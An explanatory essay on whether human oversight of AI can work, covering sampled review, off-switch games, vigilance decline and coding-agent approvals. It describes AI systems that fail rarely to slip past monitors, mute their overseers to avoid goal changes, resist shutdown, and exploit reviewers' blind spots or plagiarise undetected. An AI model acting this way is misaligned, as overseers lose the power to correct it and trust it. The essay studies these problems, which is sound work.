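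A clean record isn't very reassuring either. If the reviewer finds no mistakes in a year of 3,650 reviews, the true rate could still easily be as high as one in 1,200 decisions, or more than 800 mistakes a day. Sampling treats reviewed and unreviewed decisions alike, but it provides little information about events too rare for the reviews to detect.

This may be tolerable for double payments, since families will notice some of them and complain, and the company can refund the money. It would be less tolerable if the system mistakenly cashed in people's pensions and nobody could reverse it. The reviewer's answer would still improve later decisions, but it wouldn't help the people who had already lost their pensions.

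Christiano later made this distinction precise in *Low-stakes alignment*. A situation is *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so we care only about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires, among other things, that AI systems cannot corrupt their training or take resources out of human control before retraining changes their behavior.

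His formal version uses three quantities. Let *ρ* be the largest difference that one decision can make to the expected outcome, assuming the system behaves perfectly afterwards. Let *k* be the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has learned from a given decision. After *T* decisions, the system's total shortfall compared with a fully aligned one should be at most a constant multiple of

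*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

When the number of decisions quadruples, the bound on total loss then only doubles, so the bound on average loss per decision halves. The product *ρ* × *k* is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it, and the bound is useful only if that damage is small compared with the total at stake. If each decision can lose at most a dollar and the company retrains every night, the product is a million dollars. But the system can't learn from a mistake that nobody has labeled. If a fault turns up in the reviews only once every 1,000 days, the delay is about 1,000 days, however often the engineers retrain.

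Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for a well-behaved class of learning problems that doesn't include neural networks. Christiano expected neural networks to behave similarly. He also warned that low stakes don't make a situation safe, because a long series of small changes can still lead to a very bad outcome if people can't understand any of them.

Sampling isn't enough when the stakes are high. Daniel Ziegler, who led a team at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explained why to Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Good oversight may involve many people or many runs of an AI system, so developers probably can't afford it all the time once a system is in use. The system then has to be right every time, or very nearly. Ziegler also described how a deceptive system could get around the coin. Even if it can't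 tell training from deployment, it could misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably never do so in training but probably would during the much longer period of use. At one failure in ten million decisions, the assistants in the example would fail every ten days, and the reviewer would see a failure about once in 2,700 years.

Ziegler's team searched for rare failures instead of waiting for them. They trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt, paid people to write such continuations that it would miss, and added the successful attempts to its training data. Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The classifier became harder to fool with the kinds of attack it had trained on, but probably not with others, and the extra training didn't measurably improve its reliability on ordinary text.

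### Why a system might shut off its own feedback

So far the system has cooperated, but it may do better by its own measure if it doesn't. Suppose the assistant believes the family wants a new kitchen and scores its plans by how well they serve that goal. To use made-up numbers, the plan scores 10 if the assistant keeps saving, but the assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that the family will change its mind and redirect the money, which would lower the score to 2. Leaving the family's messages switched on is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, while muting them is worth 10. The assistant can prefer muting them without disliking correction, as long as it judges a future change of goal by the goal it has today.

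One reply is to make the system uncertain about what people want, so that a correction counts as information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of this idea. A robot can immediately take an action worth *U* to a human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot has the same objective as the human but is uncertain about *U*.

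A rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot the good outcomes without the bad ones, and is never worse than acting at once. If the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

For example, suppose an investment will either earn the family $100 or cost it $200. The table compares the expected result of investing at once with that of asking the family first, both when the family always answers correctly and when it answers wrongly 5% of the time.

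| Assistant's confidence that the investment is good | Invest at once | Ask a family that is always right | Ask a family that is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $40 | $80 | $74 |
| 99% | $97 | $99 | $94 |

When the assistant is 80% confident, asking is much better even if the family sometimes answers wrongly. At 99%, asking is worth only $2 more even if the family is always right, so the assistant does better to go ahead alone if the family occasionally makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern with a more forgiving model of human error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. They gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch.

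This complicates continual feedback, because the more the family tells the assistant, the more certain it becomes and the less it has to gain from listening. That does little harm if the assistant has learned what they want. But if its list of possible goals never included the right one, it may become confident in a wrong one and stop deferring when the family needs to correct it. The game also leaves out the possibility that a capable system could disable the switch first and then learn what people want by some other means. And waiting helps only if a human is there to answer before the robot acts, which Christiano's late reviewer may not be.

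*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) cites a version of the off-switch game by Garber and colleagues in which the human and the robot have different information. In this version, even a robot with exactly the same preferences as the human may resist being shut down, because it has information the human lacks.

Christiano did not claim that the counterfactual loop solved the problem. In the Arbital essay he wrote that all approaches to oversight require the system to "go along with it", since a flexible autonomous system would have many opportunities to cut the human out. Developers must either make that impossible or, more likely, make sure the system has no motive to do it. The predictor adds another possible point of failure, but he considered this minor compared with the communication channel, the human's understanding and the code that acts on the human's answer. He also thought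 predicted oversight takes little enough effort to cover the details of every plan, including any step that would remove the human. An assistant that predicts how its account keeper would answer "may I mute your messages?" should predict a no. That protects the family only if the prediction is right and the assistant obeys it.

### Letting the system decide when to ask

The result of a coin flip doesn't depend on how risky a decision is. A machine that can recognize risky decisions could ask for help only when it needs it. Overman and Bayati modeled this as a game between an existing AI agent, whose training they left unchanged, and a human overseer. At each step, the agent proposes an action and a control layer chooses to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*. At the same moment, the human chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks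 and the human oversees. If the agent plays, its action goes ahead even if the human chose to oversee. Overman and Bayati deliberately left out a human override, to model systems so autonomous that forcing them to stop is impractical or impossible.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the agent's wish for independence can't hurt the human. It assumes a *Markov potential game*, in which any change that a player makes to its own strategy alters its own expected payoff by exactly as much as it alters one shared quantity, *Φ*. The two payoffs then take this form:

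agent's payoff = *Φ* + a term that depends only on the human's strategy

human's payoff = *Φ* + a term that depends only on the agent's strategy

Suppose the agent benefits from switching from asking to playing in one situation. The human's strategy hasn't changed, so the gain must have come from *Φ*, and the human shares it. The human could still lose through the second term, so the theorem needs an "ask-burden" assumption that this term doesn't fall when the agent asks less. Under both conditions, a switch to playing that helps the agent can't make the human worse off.

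The ask-burden assumption rules out people who benefit from the asking itself. That may exclude some real overseers, because Christiano wanted regular consultations partly to keep people in practice. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, but then the theorem adds little, because whatever is good for one is good for the other by definition. Overman and Bayati treated the conditions as instructions for designers. Their shared reward subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small ones for asking and overseeing. They proved that, with this reward, if any safe pair of strategies exists, there is one that uses the least possible oversight, and neither player can reduce the oversight further on its own without giving up safety. Someone still has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe in every situation, which continual feedback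 was supposed to avoid. If each player also has private rewards of up to *κ* per step, the agent's choice to play can leave the human worse off by up to 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight given to the future. At *γ* = 0.99, a typical value, that is 400 times *κ*.

The researchers tested the model in a small grid world. After an agent had learned an efficient route to a goal, they put lava across the route in three places. The simulated human could recognize lava but knew nothing about the goal, so when asked for help it picked a random safe move. Over training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, while the agent and the human both settled on intervening about 28% of the time. The penalty was 50 points for falling into the lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If we ignore the effect on later steps, calling the human is therefore worthwhile whenever it removes a risk of more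 than about 0.4%, so the designer's choice of penalties largely determines how often a person has to be present.

A second test used 144 office and household scenarios, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the instructions don't say clearly who the guests are. After training, the agent asked for help at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. But a language model played the human, so the overseer was always available and never got tired. Both players also learned from penalties for violations, which is fine in a simulation but not where even a single violation is unacceptable.

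Robotics researchers have gone further and given the machine the job of stepping in. When a robot arm learns by trial and error, a skilled operator often has to watch throughout and take over when it gets stuck. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained a scheduler to do most of this. The scheduler repeatedly chooses among the robot's own developing policy, a controller that steers the arm back toward a successful demonstration, and a program of movements suited to the task. It learns which choice works best and is penalized for using help. It must also periodically leave the robot unaided, because constant help would hide whether the robot still needs it. If the robot passes several of these trials in a row, the unaided periods get longer.

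On five tasks with a single robot arm, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel, the trained robots succeeded 89.67% of the time, while the best earlier methods reached 83.67%. Humans controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 14.29% to 54.03% under the other methods. The robot still received assistance in 56% of steps, but mostly from software. As its skill improved on one task, moving a ring, its share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

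These figures count the steps in which a person was controlling the arm, not the time spent standing by. Lin and colleagues kept human takeover as a safety backstop, which people used mostly early in training, when the robot was most likely to do something unsafe. So the operator had far less to do, but someone still had to be within reach of the controls.

### How closely people watch agents in use

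Something similar has happened with AI agents that do office and programming work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined about a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its Claude models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most of this work probably came close to Christiano's low-stakes condition, but 0.8% of a million is 8,000 apparently irreversible actions. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't see whether customers had people checking the results later.

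Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, supervised it differently as they gained experience. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic took this as a sign that they were monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary, although interruptions don't show how closely they were watching the rest of the time. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it.

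OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated monitoring for the company's internal agents, with people responding to what the software finds.

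## Do overseers stay attentive?

An overseer can be present for every decision without reading any of them. In his 2014 essay, Christiano argued that if Hugh, his imagined overseer, became this apathetic, the agent Arthur would merely do lazy work, and people would soon notice. He called this failing gracefully.

### Graceful failure

An invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose the household assistant is choosing where to put the family's savings. A sound savings account deserves a rating of 0.9 and looks like it. A bad investment deserves 0, but its one-line summary is so attractive that the account keeper would give it a 1 without reading further. If the account keeper reads the full documents a fraction *p* of the time, the assistant should expect these ratings:

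savings account: 0.9

bad investment: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*

The assistant chooses the savings account as long as *p* is above 0.1, and always chooses the bad investment if *p* is below that. The account keeper can therefore skip almost nine documents in ten and still get good decisions, because the occasional zero lowers the average that the assistant predicts.

How much the account keeper has to read depends on how many investments the assistant considers. With only three, the most attractive bad one might have a summary worth 0.92, and reading about 2% of the documents would be enough to rule it out. With a million, the assistant will probably find a worthless one with a perfect summary.

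Christiano saw this problem. He wrote that Hugh might give high ratings to actions he doesn't understand, and that an agent maximizing his approval might find and take those actions. He proposed making Arthur's thinking approval-directed too, so that Arthur would take each step of reasoning only if Hugh would approve of it, and therefore wouldn't go looking for Hugh's blind spots. In a later online discussion of the essay, one commenter imagined a program that shows every possible action to a simulated Hugh, and warned that it would eventually find one that brainwashes him into approving. A reply conceded that a long enough search will always find actions that Hugh misjudges, and suggested that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever proposes the actions. In practice, an apathetic Hugh may not be. The search also doesn't require cunning. The Road Runner agent found a gap in its oversight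 by trial and error, and most of the deaths stopped once the researchers had corrected the wrong labels.

Graceful failure also depends on somebody noticing. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about factories and aircraft in which computers do the routine work and people supervise them. Engineers of the time thought people had an advantage over machines because human performance declines gradually under strain. Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because a gradual decline is hard for a supervisor to spot. She also warned that a control system can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. For example, a household assistant might get a little sloppier every month while topping up the family's current account from savings, so that the balance always looks normal. Each mistake would be small, as Christiano expected,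 but the family might not notice for years.

### Asking people to be careful

In his essay on the human side of the interaction, Shah treated the overseer's behavior as something designers could train. He noted that AI researchers already learn to write reward functions that produce the right behavior, and that each way of learning from people requires its own kind of care. Learning from demonstrations requires people to perform the task as well as possible. Inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the training environment, so the designer has to test the reward thoroughly there but can worry less about other environments.

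Shah hoped that overseers could relax once systems had learned to keep options open. This seems reasonable for a general lesson, since the family may not have to teach an assistant again once it has learned to prefer decisions it can reverse. But overseers also have to catch new mistakes. Psychologists have found that people struggle to stay careful for an hour, and overseers would have to do so for years because new mistakes can appear at any time.

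### Watching for rare events

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying in 1943 why air force radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a clock with a single pointer that moved in small jumps, about one a second, and occasionally made a double jump. People watched it, typically for two hours, and pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump. After half an hour, operators had lost about 10% to 15% of their efficiency. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

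*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews some 75 years of research on the decline in vigilance over time. Mackworth found that he could reduce or eliminate the decline by telling people how they were doing, giving them a half-hour break or interrupting them with a telephone call. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In another early experiment, people watched a similar clock while also responding to flashes of light, and a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. These results suggest that Shah's training would help more if it told overseers how accurate their answers were than if it only told them to think harder.

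Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Many of them use *signal detection theory*, which separates how well an observer can tell targets from other events and how readily the observer reports one. The first quantity is called sensitivity:

*d*′ = (average impression made by targets − average impression made by other events) / standard deviation

The second is the *criterion*, or how strong an impression has to be before the observer reports it. After an hour of invoices, an account keeper may no longer be able to tell a forged one from a real one, which would be a drop in sensitivity. Or the forgery may still look slightly wrong, but not wrong enough to mention, which would be a stricter criterion. Two studies published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions about which of these changes, and later experiments did not settle the matter. Klein and Feltmate also discussed the possibility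 that people stop looking for a while. The right remedy depends on the cause, because telling an account keeper that false alarms are welcome might help with a strict criterion, but not if the account keeper has stopped looking at the invoices.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment resembling airport baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when fewer than one in a hundred did. This may be partly because people change their criterion, requiring stronger evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. In one study that Klein and Feltmate reviewed, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and reported when one was slightly larger than the rest. When larger disks appeared more often, people caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

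### Why a reliable system is hard to monitor

A better system makes fewer mistakes, so its overseer is looking for rarer events. Even a perfectly rational overseer would then become less suspicious. Suppose 90% of an assistant's bad transfers look odd, but so do 5% of its good ones. The chance that an odd-looking transfer is really bad depends on how often the assistant makes bad ones:

| Share of all transfers that are bad | Chance that an odd-looking transfer is bad |
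|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |

With the worst of these assistants, two out of three suspicions are right. With the best, the account keeper investigates about 56 odd-looking transfers for each bad one, and may reasonably decide that checking isn't worth the trouble. Not checking saves time every week, but the keeper then won't catch a bad transfer that empties the pension.

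Bainbridge thought operators would not monitor a system effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. Managers could require them to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose the skills they would need in an emergency, because they no longer practice them. In manually controlled plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer has had no such preparation. The job is also boring, and Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the night shift switched to manual control unless management was present.

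This leads to Bainbridge's best-known irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators, because operators seldom have to step in. She suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Christiano's idea of a few careful reviews a day has a similar purpose, although reviewing a decision gives less practice than making one. Bainbridge advised against making the computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting it.

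Bainbridge overstated the evidence on attention, however. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and that monitoring for unlikely faults is therefore "humanly impossible". Mackworth's operators got worse after half an hour, but they did not become useless. Bainbridge's paper mainly analyzes how people and machines share work, and it doesn't measure how much worse supervisors get as a system improves.

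People may also accept a computer's answer when they have reason to doubt it, a tendency known as *automation bias*. The computer's help can also make them too confident in the result. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Other people rely on the computer too little. Bainbridge described a study in which operators made every decision themselves despite having a computer to help, so checking its advice only added to their work and the overall result was worse.

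### When trainers stop responding

People who train AI systems also give less feedback over time, though not necessarily because they are tired. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) taught agents two tasks in the video game Minecraft, walking to a gold block in the middle of a room and patrolling the edge of the room clockwise. Two of the researchers served as trainers, who watched the agent as it moved and gave it positive or negative signals. Their method, Deep COACH, needed fewer than a hundred signals and 10 to 15 minutes per task. The trainers gave most of their feedback early on, while the agent was making mistakes, and almost none by the end of the patrol task.

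Arumugam and colleagues interpreted this as satisfaction. Earlier experiments had found that people stop praising an agent for repeating something it already does well. Deep COACH therefore treats a trainer's signal as an estimate of an action's *advantage*:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *Q* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then behaves as usual, and *V* is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. If an agent usually walks into the wall, turning right has a large advantage. Once it always turns right, that action no longer has an advantage, and the trainer has no feedback left to give.

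The results give this interpretation some support. When the agent temporarily lost its learned patrol behavior and cut across the room, the trainers gave more feedback again, so they must have been watching. But the researchers did not test for fatigue, and the trainers had little opportunity to get tired. The sessions were shorter than the half-hour after which Mackworth's operators declined, and the trainers took several hours off between trials. They were also testing their own invention, which presumably held their interest. A hired trainer several weeks into a contract might fall silent because they had stopped watching, and Deep COACH would record the same zero as it does when a trainer is satisfied.

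Raters who are paid to compare clips or answers can't just stop responding, because they have a quota to finish. A bored rater can instead click at random or hand the questions to a chatbot. Preference learning partly allows for random clicking by assuming that 10% of answers are random.

### Approving what coding agents do

Coding agents have recently given researchers far more data on how people approve actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, such as a request to run a command. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because someone who read every request would also approve almost all of them if most were safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for its work. They were evidently willing to refuse, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

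The company also tested attention more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users reject 3% of all requests, so the testers who had seen the most requests were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than users normally are to refuse a routine one.

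This is alarming, but the exact figures call for caution. Anthropic published them to support its decision to let an automated check replace most permission requests. The testers were working in a test environment, and people might check more carefully when their own files are at risk. Some of the decline within sessions could also have come from differences between testers, if those who clicked through fastest were the most likely to reach 50 requests. Still, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions, cites research that found a similar decline, in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly.

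Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In an earlier study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had interpreted experienced users' more frequent interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but the reasons people gave for interrupting make this less reassuring. In Anthropic's classification, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These users were checking whether the work was going well, but they might not have noticed a dangerous command.

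People also seem to become more lenient when they review finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.6% in the later part. About half the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of all reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

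In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient toward everyone. The agents' pull requests had not become smaller either, so a change in size doesn't explain why reviewers approved more of them. Yu and colleagues thought habituation was the most likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut back most on comments. This is weak evidence, since a reviewer who finds fewer problems in the code has less to comment on, however carefully they read it. The agents all received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. Planting known faults, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, would be a better way to separate inattention from deserved trust.

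### What attentive oversight requires

Developers' arguments that their systems are safe can also depend on people paying attention. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In one step, Google DeepMind compared the model to an employee, and reasoned that because ordinary oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to succeed.

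Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) objected in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the case never specified what this oversight would involve in practice. AI systems can work faster than employees and produce more than people can realistically review, and many copies can make the same mistake. Their overseers are also vulnerable to automation bias, time pressure and *alert fatigue*, in which people stop responding to warnings because they see so many. The reviewers pointed out that severe harm doesn't always require stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the company over $460 million.

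The reviewers also described how oversight could weaken from one model to the next. Staff might come to rely too much on a model, the organization might relax its safeguards, and a later model might exploit the gaps. This could happen even if the first model were aligned. The reviewers brainstormed these scenarios and had little contact with DeepMind, so they identified a plausible danger but did not show that the company's oversight had weakened.

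In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out what overseers need in order to reduce harm. To monitor a system, they must have the relevant information, notice signs of trouble in it, and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action to take. Someone who keeps a household's accounts and approves everything unread may have all the right documents and full authority over the money, but will not notice when something is wrong.

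The account keeper's attitude may be only part of the problem. Gaube and colleagues noted that people are bad at long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting a system's output quickly. Bad interfaces can also hide warning signs. Responsibility has to be clear too, because when the researchers applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take full responsibility. They also tried the framework in three other areas, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. They found it useful for identifying weak points but did not measure whether it made oversight more effective.

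Better working conditions could help overseers notice more, but even careful overseers would still make some errors. A well-rested bookkeeper with plenty of time can read every page of a pension contract and still misjudge it.

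## Can overseers judge work they could not do themselves?

Even a careful overseer can misjudge a pension contract, and any system that learns from the overseer's judgements will learn the mistake too. Christiano accepted this in his 2014 essay, where the agent Arthur's decisions are limited by his own ability or that of his overseer, Hugh, whichever is lower. If Arthur turned out smarter than Hugh expected, Christiano wrote, the only problem would be that Arthur couldn't use all of his intelligence to devise excellent plans. He called this problem serious but said people could fix it by trial and error.

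That is a fair description of what happens when Hugh overlooks good actions. When he overrates bad ones, the result can be worse. Suppose a household assistant searches thousands of financial products and finds three candidates. It knows what each is really worth to the family, on a scale from 0 to 10, and it can predict what the person who keeps the accounts will think:

| Product | Real value | Account keeper's rating |
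|---|---|---|
| Ordinary savings account | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual pension arrangement | 8 | 3 |
| Fund with hidden charges | 1 | 7 |

If the account keeper's only mistake were to underrate the pension arrangement, the assistant would choose the savings account, and the family would only miss a better option. But the fund has the highest rating, so an approval-directed assistant chooses it. Working alone, the account keeper would probably never have found the fund and would have settled for the savings account, so the assistant's skill at searching has left the family worse off than it would have been without an assistant.

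An account keeper who knows their own limits could refuse anything they don't understand, but they would then reject the pension arrangement along with the fund. Christiano later illustrated the dilemma with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and give up many things their AI could do for them. He also expected competition to push people toward whichever AI works best, which would make it hard to keep refusing.

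People often escape this dilemma by judging suggestions by their results. If the assistant's last 20 puzzling suggestions all made money, the account keeper may reasonably accept the next one. Christiano thought overseers needed this kind of reasoning, but a commenter illustrated a weakness in it with an example from computer security. An administrator with an imperfect detector of network attacks tries out various defenses. One of them happens to stop the detector from noticing attacks, which gives it the best record, so the administrator uses it more.

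### What the system knows and the overseer doesn't

If the overseer's ability is the limit, the obvious remedy is an overseer who is more able than the system. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who wrote under the username jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, argued that this isn't enough. Let *U*(*y*) be the real value of an action *y*, and *B*(*y*) the reward that the overseer gives it. The overseer doesn't have to get every value right. The reward only has to be an *efficient* estimate relative to the system, which means that the system can't predict which way the overseer will err:

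E[*U*(*y*) − *B*(*y*)] = 0 for every action *y*, given everything the system knows

When this holds, the action with the highest expected reward is also the one the system expects to be best. An account keeper may harmlessly misjudge next year's share prices, as long as the assistant can't foresee them either. Christiano proposed a similar standard in an essay on designing rewards, writing that a reward might only need to capture people's preferences "for all that the agent can tell".

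Even a clever overseer can fall short of this standard, because the system may have considered things the overseer didn't when it chose its action. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a system that learns to write novels from human-written ones. Such a system might be much less intelligent than its readers and still fool them by copying a novel and rewording it enough that a text search wouldn't find the original. Readers would recognize the plagiarism if they compared the two books, but they don't know which book the system copied.

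Being right on average doesn't help the reader, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the best novel the system can write by itself deserves 6 out of 10, while a reworded classic reads like a 9 and deserves 0. A reader who suspects that one in ten such polished novels is a copy will give each of them 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. The system can tell whether it has copied, and copying earns it 8.1 instead of 6. The reader could become so suspicious that polished novels score below 6, but then a system capable of writing a great original novel would gain nothing by doing so.

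*Informed oversight* is the problem of giving an overseer access to what the system knows about its own action. jessicat reduced it to a mathematical case using a one-way function, whose input nobody can practically recover from its output. Suppose the overseer wants outputs that come from inputs beginning with 111. The system can quickly pick such an input and compute the output. The overseer sees only the output and can't tell what the input was, so greater intelligence doesn't help the overseer decide what to reward.

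Giving overseers more time wouldn't help much either. Scalable oversight, as Amodei and colleagues defined it, deals with feedback that is hard to obtain. Taylor and colleagues distinguished it from informed oversight, where feedback may be easy to obtain but the system is complex and possibly deceptive.

One possible solution is to show the overseer how the system reached its decision, which Christiano noted is feasible in some cases. If a painting program looks up other artworks while it paints, the overseer can check which ones it looked at. The overseer would need new techniques if the program had instead memorized the artworks during training.

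Christiano also suggested training the system to produce a report along with each action. A system that wrote a novel might list the books it had drawn on. Developers would have to reward the system for an informative report even when it ruins the novel's score. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that nobody knew what such reports should contain in general. A list of books would expose plagiarism but not a message hidden in the text or some other offense nobody had thought of.

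### Scores and comparisons

People also contradict themselves when nothing is hidden from them. In his essay on rewards, Christiano wrote that a human judge "has no hope of making globally consistent judgments" about which outcomes are better. He hoped only that people would be right when the answer was obvious and roughly right otherwise. Asking them for numbers makes their judgments worse. His example was an overseer who decides whether a cup of coffee would be good for Alice by estimating how happy she will be in a year with and without it, then subtracting.

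Suppose, for illustration, that Alice's happiness would be 70.1 out of 100 with the coffee and 70.0 without it, and that the overseer's estimates are typically off by about 5 points in either direction. These errors are so much larger than the difference that the overseer would favor the right option only about 50.6% of the time. If the overseer instead asks directly whether the coffee is a good idea, most of what they don't know about Alice's year no longer matters. With a typical error of 0.1 points in that comparison, they would be right about 84% of the time.

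Christiano therefore suggested replacing the score with a comparison, *C*(*a*, *a*′), which measures how much better action *a* is than action *a*′. Swapping the two actions reverses the sign:

*C*(*a*′, *a*) = −*C*(*a*, *a*′)

Two agents then play a game in which each proposes an action and is rewarded according to how strongly its proposal is preferred to its rival's. This works even if the preferences are circular. Suppose a family prefers a new kitchen to a holiday, a holiday to a car, and a car to a new kitchen, all by the same margin. No set of scores can fit those preferences, but the game still has an equilibrium, in which each agent proposes each option a third of the time. Christiano guaranteed only that, at equilibrium, the agent won't do anything unambiguously worse than another option it could think of.

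Comparing two options removes errors that affect both equally, but not a bias toward one of them. An account keeper who overrates funds with glossy brochures will also prefer those funds in a comparison. Comparing can also be difficult because the family can usually carry out only one of the two actions. The account keeper may see how the chosen investment did in its first month, but has to guess how the rejected one would have done.

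### Questions that nobody can answer

Comparisons don't help if people can't understand either option. Shah listed this worry in his 2019 essay on human-AI interaction and gave two reasons for optimism.

One argument, from Shah, was that by the time the remaining questions are too difficult for anyone to answer, people have probably already taught the system the simple parts of what they want, and so have probably already averted an existential catastrophe. This is persuasive for difficult questions about values. A family agonizing over whether to spend its money on a kitchen or a grandchild's education has presumably already made clear that it doesn't want to lose the money.

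Shah's argument is less persuasive for difficult questions of fact. "Would this software let an intruder shut down the power grid?" involves no moral subtlety, since everyone wants the answer to be no, but finding the answer might take more expertise than anyone has. The plagiarized novel is similar. The argument works only if these questions, too, arrive late, and they may not, because a system can surpass people at programming or biology while people are still working out how to make it safe.

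Overseers may also fail before the questions get that hard. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argued that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. This partly supports Shah, since it implies that incomprehensible work isn't the most urgent problem. But it also means that people could lose track of what their systems are doing while an expert could still answer each individual question, and before anyone has settled the simple parts.

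Shah's other reason was that better AI also means better tools for overseers. He mentioned AI systems that do some of the overseer's thinking, as in recursive reward modelling, and more speculative technologies such as brain enhancement. Someone has to check these tools, and the problem of informed oversight suggests that some would help much more than others. A tool that made readers smarter might still leave them unable to spot a copied novel, while one that found the original, or detected that the system had memorized it, would reveal the copying.

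Staff at AI companies already rely on such help. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues wrote that they had no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's model to read another's output. Researchers have designed oversight methods for this purpose, but Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using them in its regular work.

### Overseers who don't know what they want

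Tools for establishing facts don't settle what people should want. Shah acknowledged that people don't fully know their own goals, and a month earlier Wei Dai had argued in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* that people's values might become unreliable when they encounter advanced AI. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them. Dai saw no reason to think that human values were free of such problems, and warned that even AI systems trying to help might trigger them by accident.

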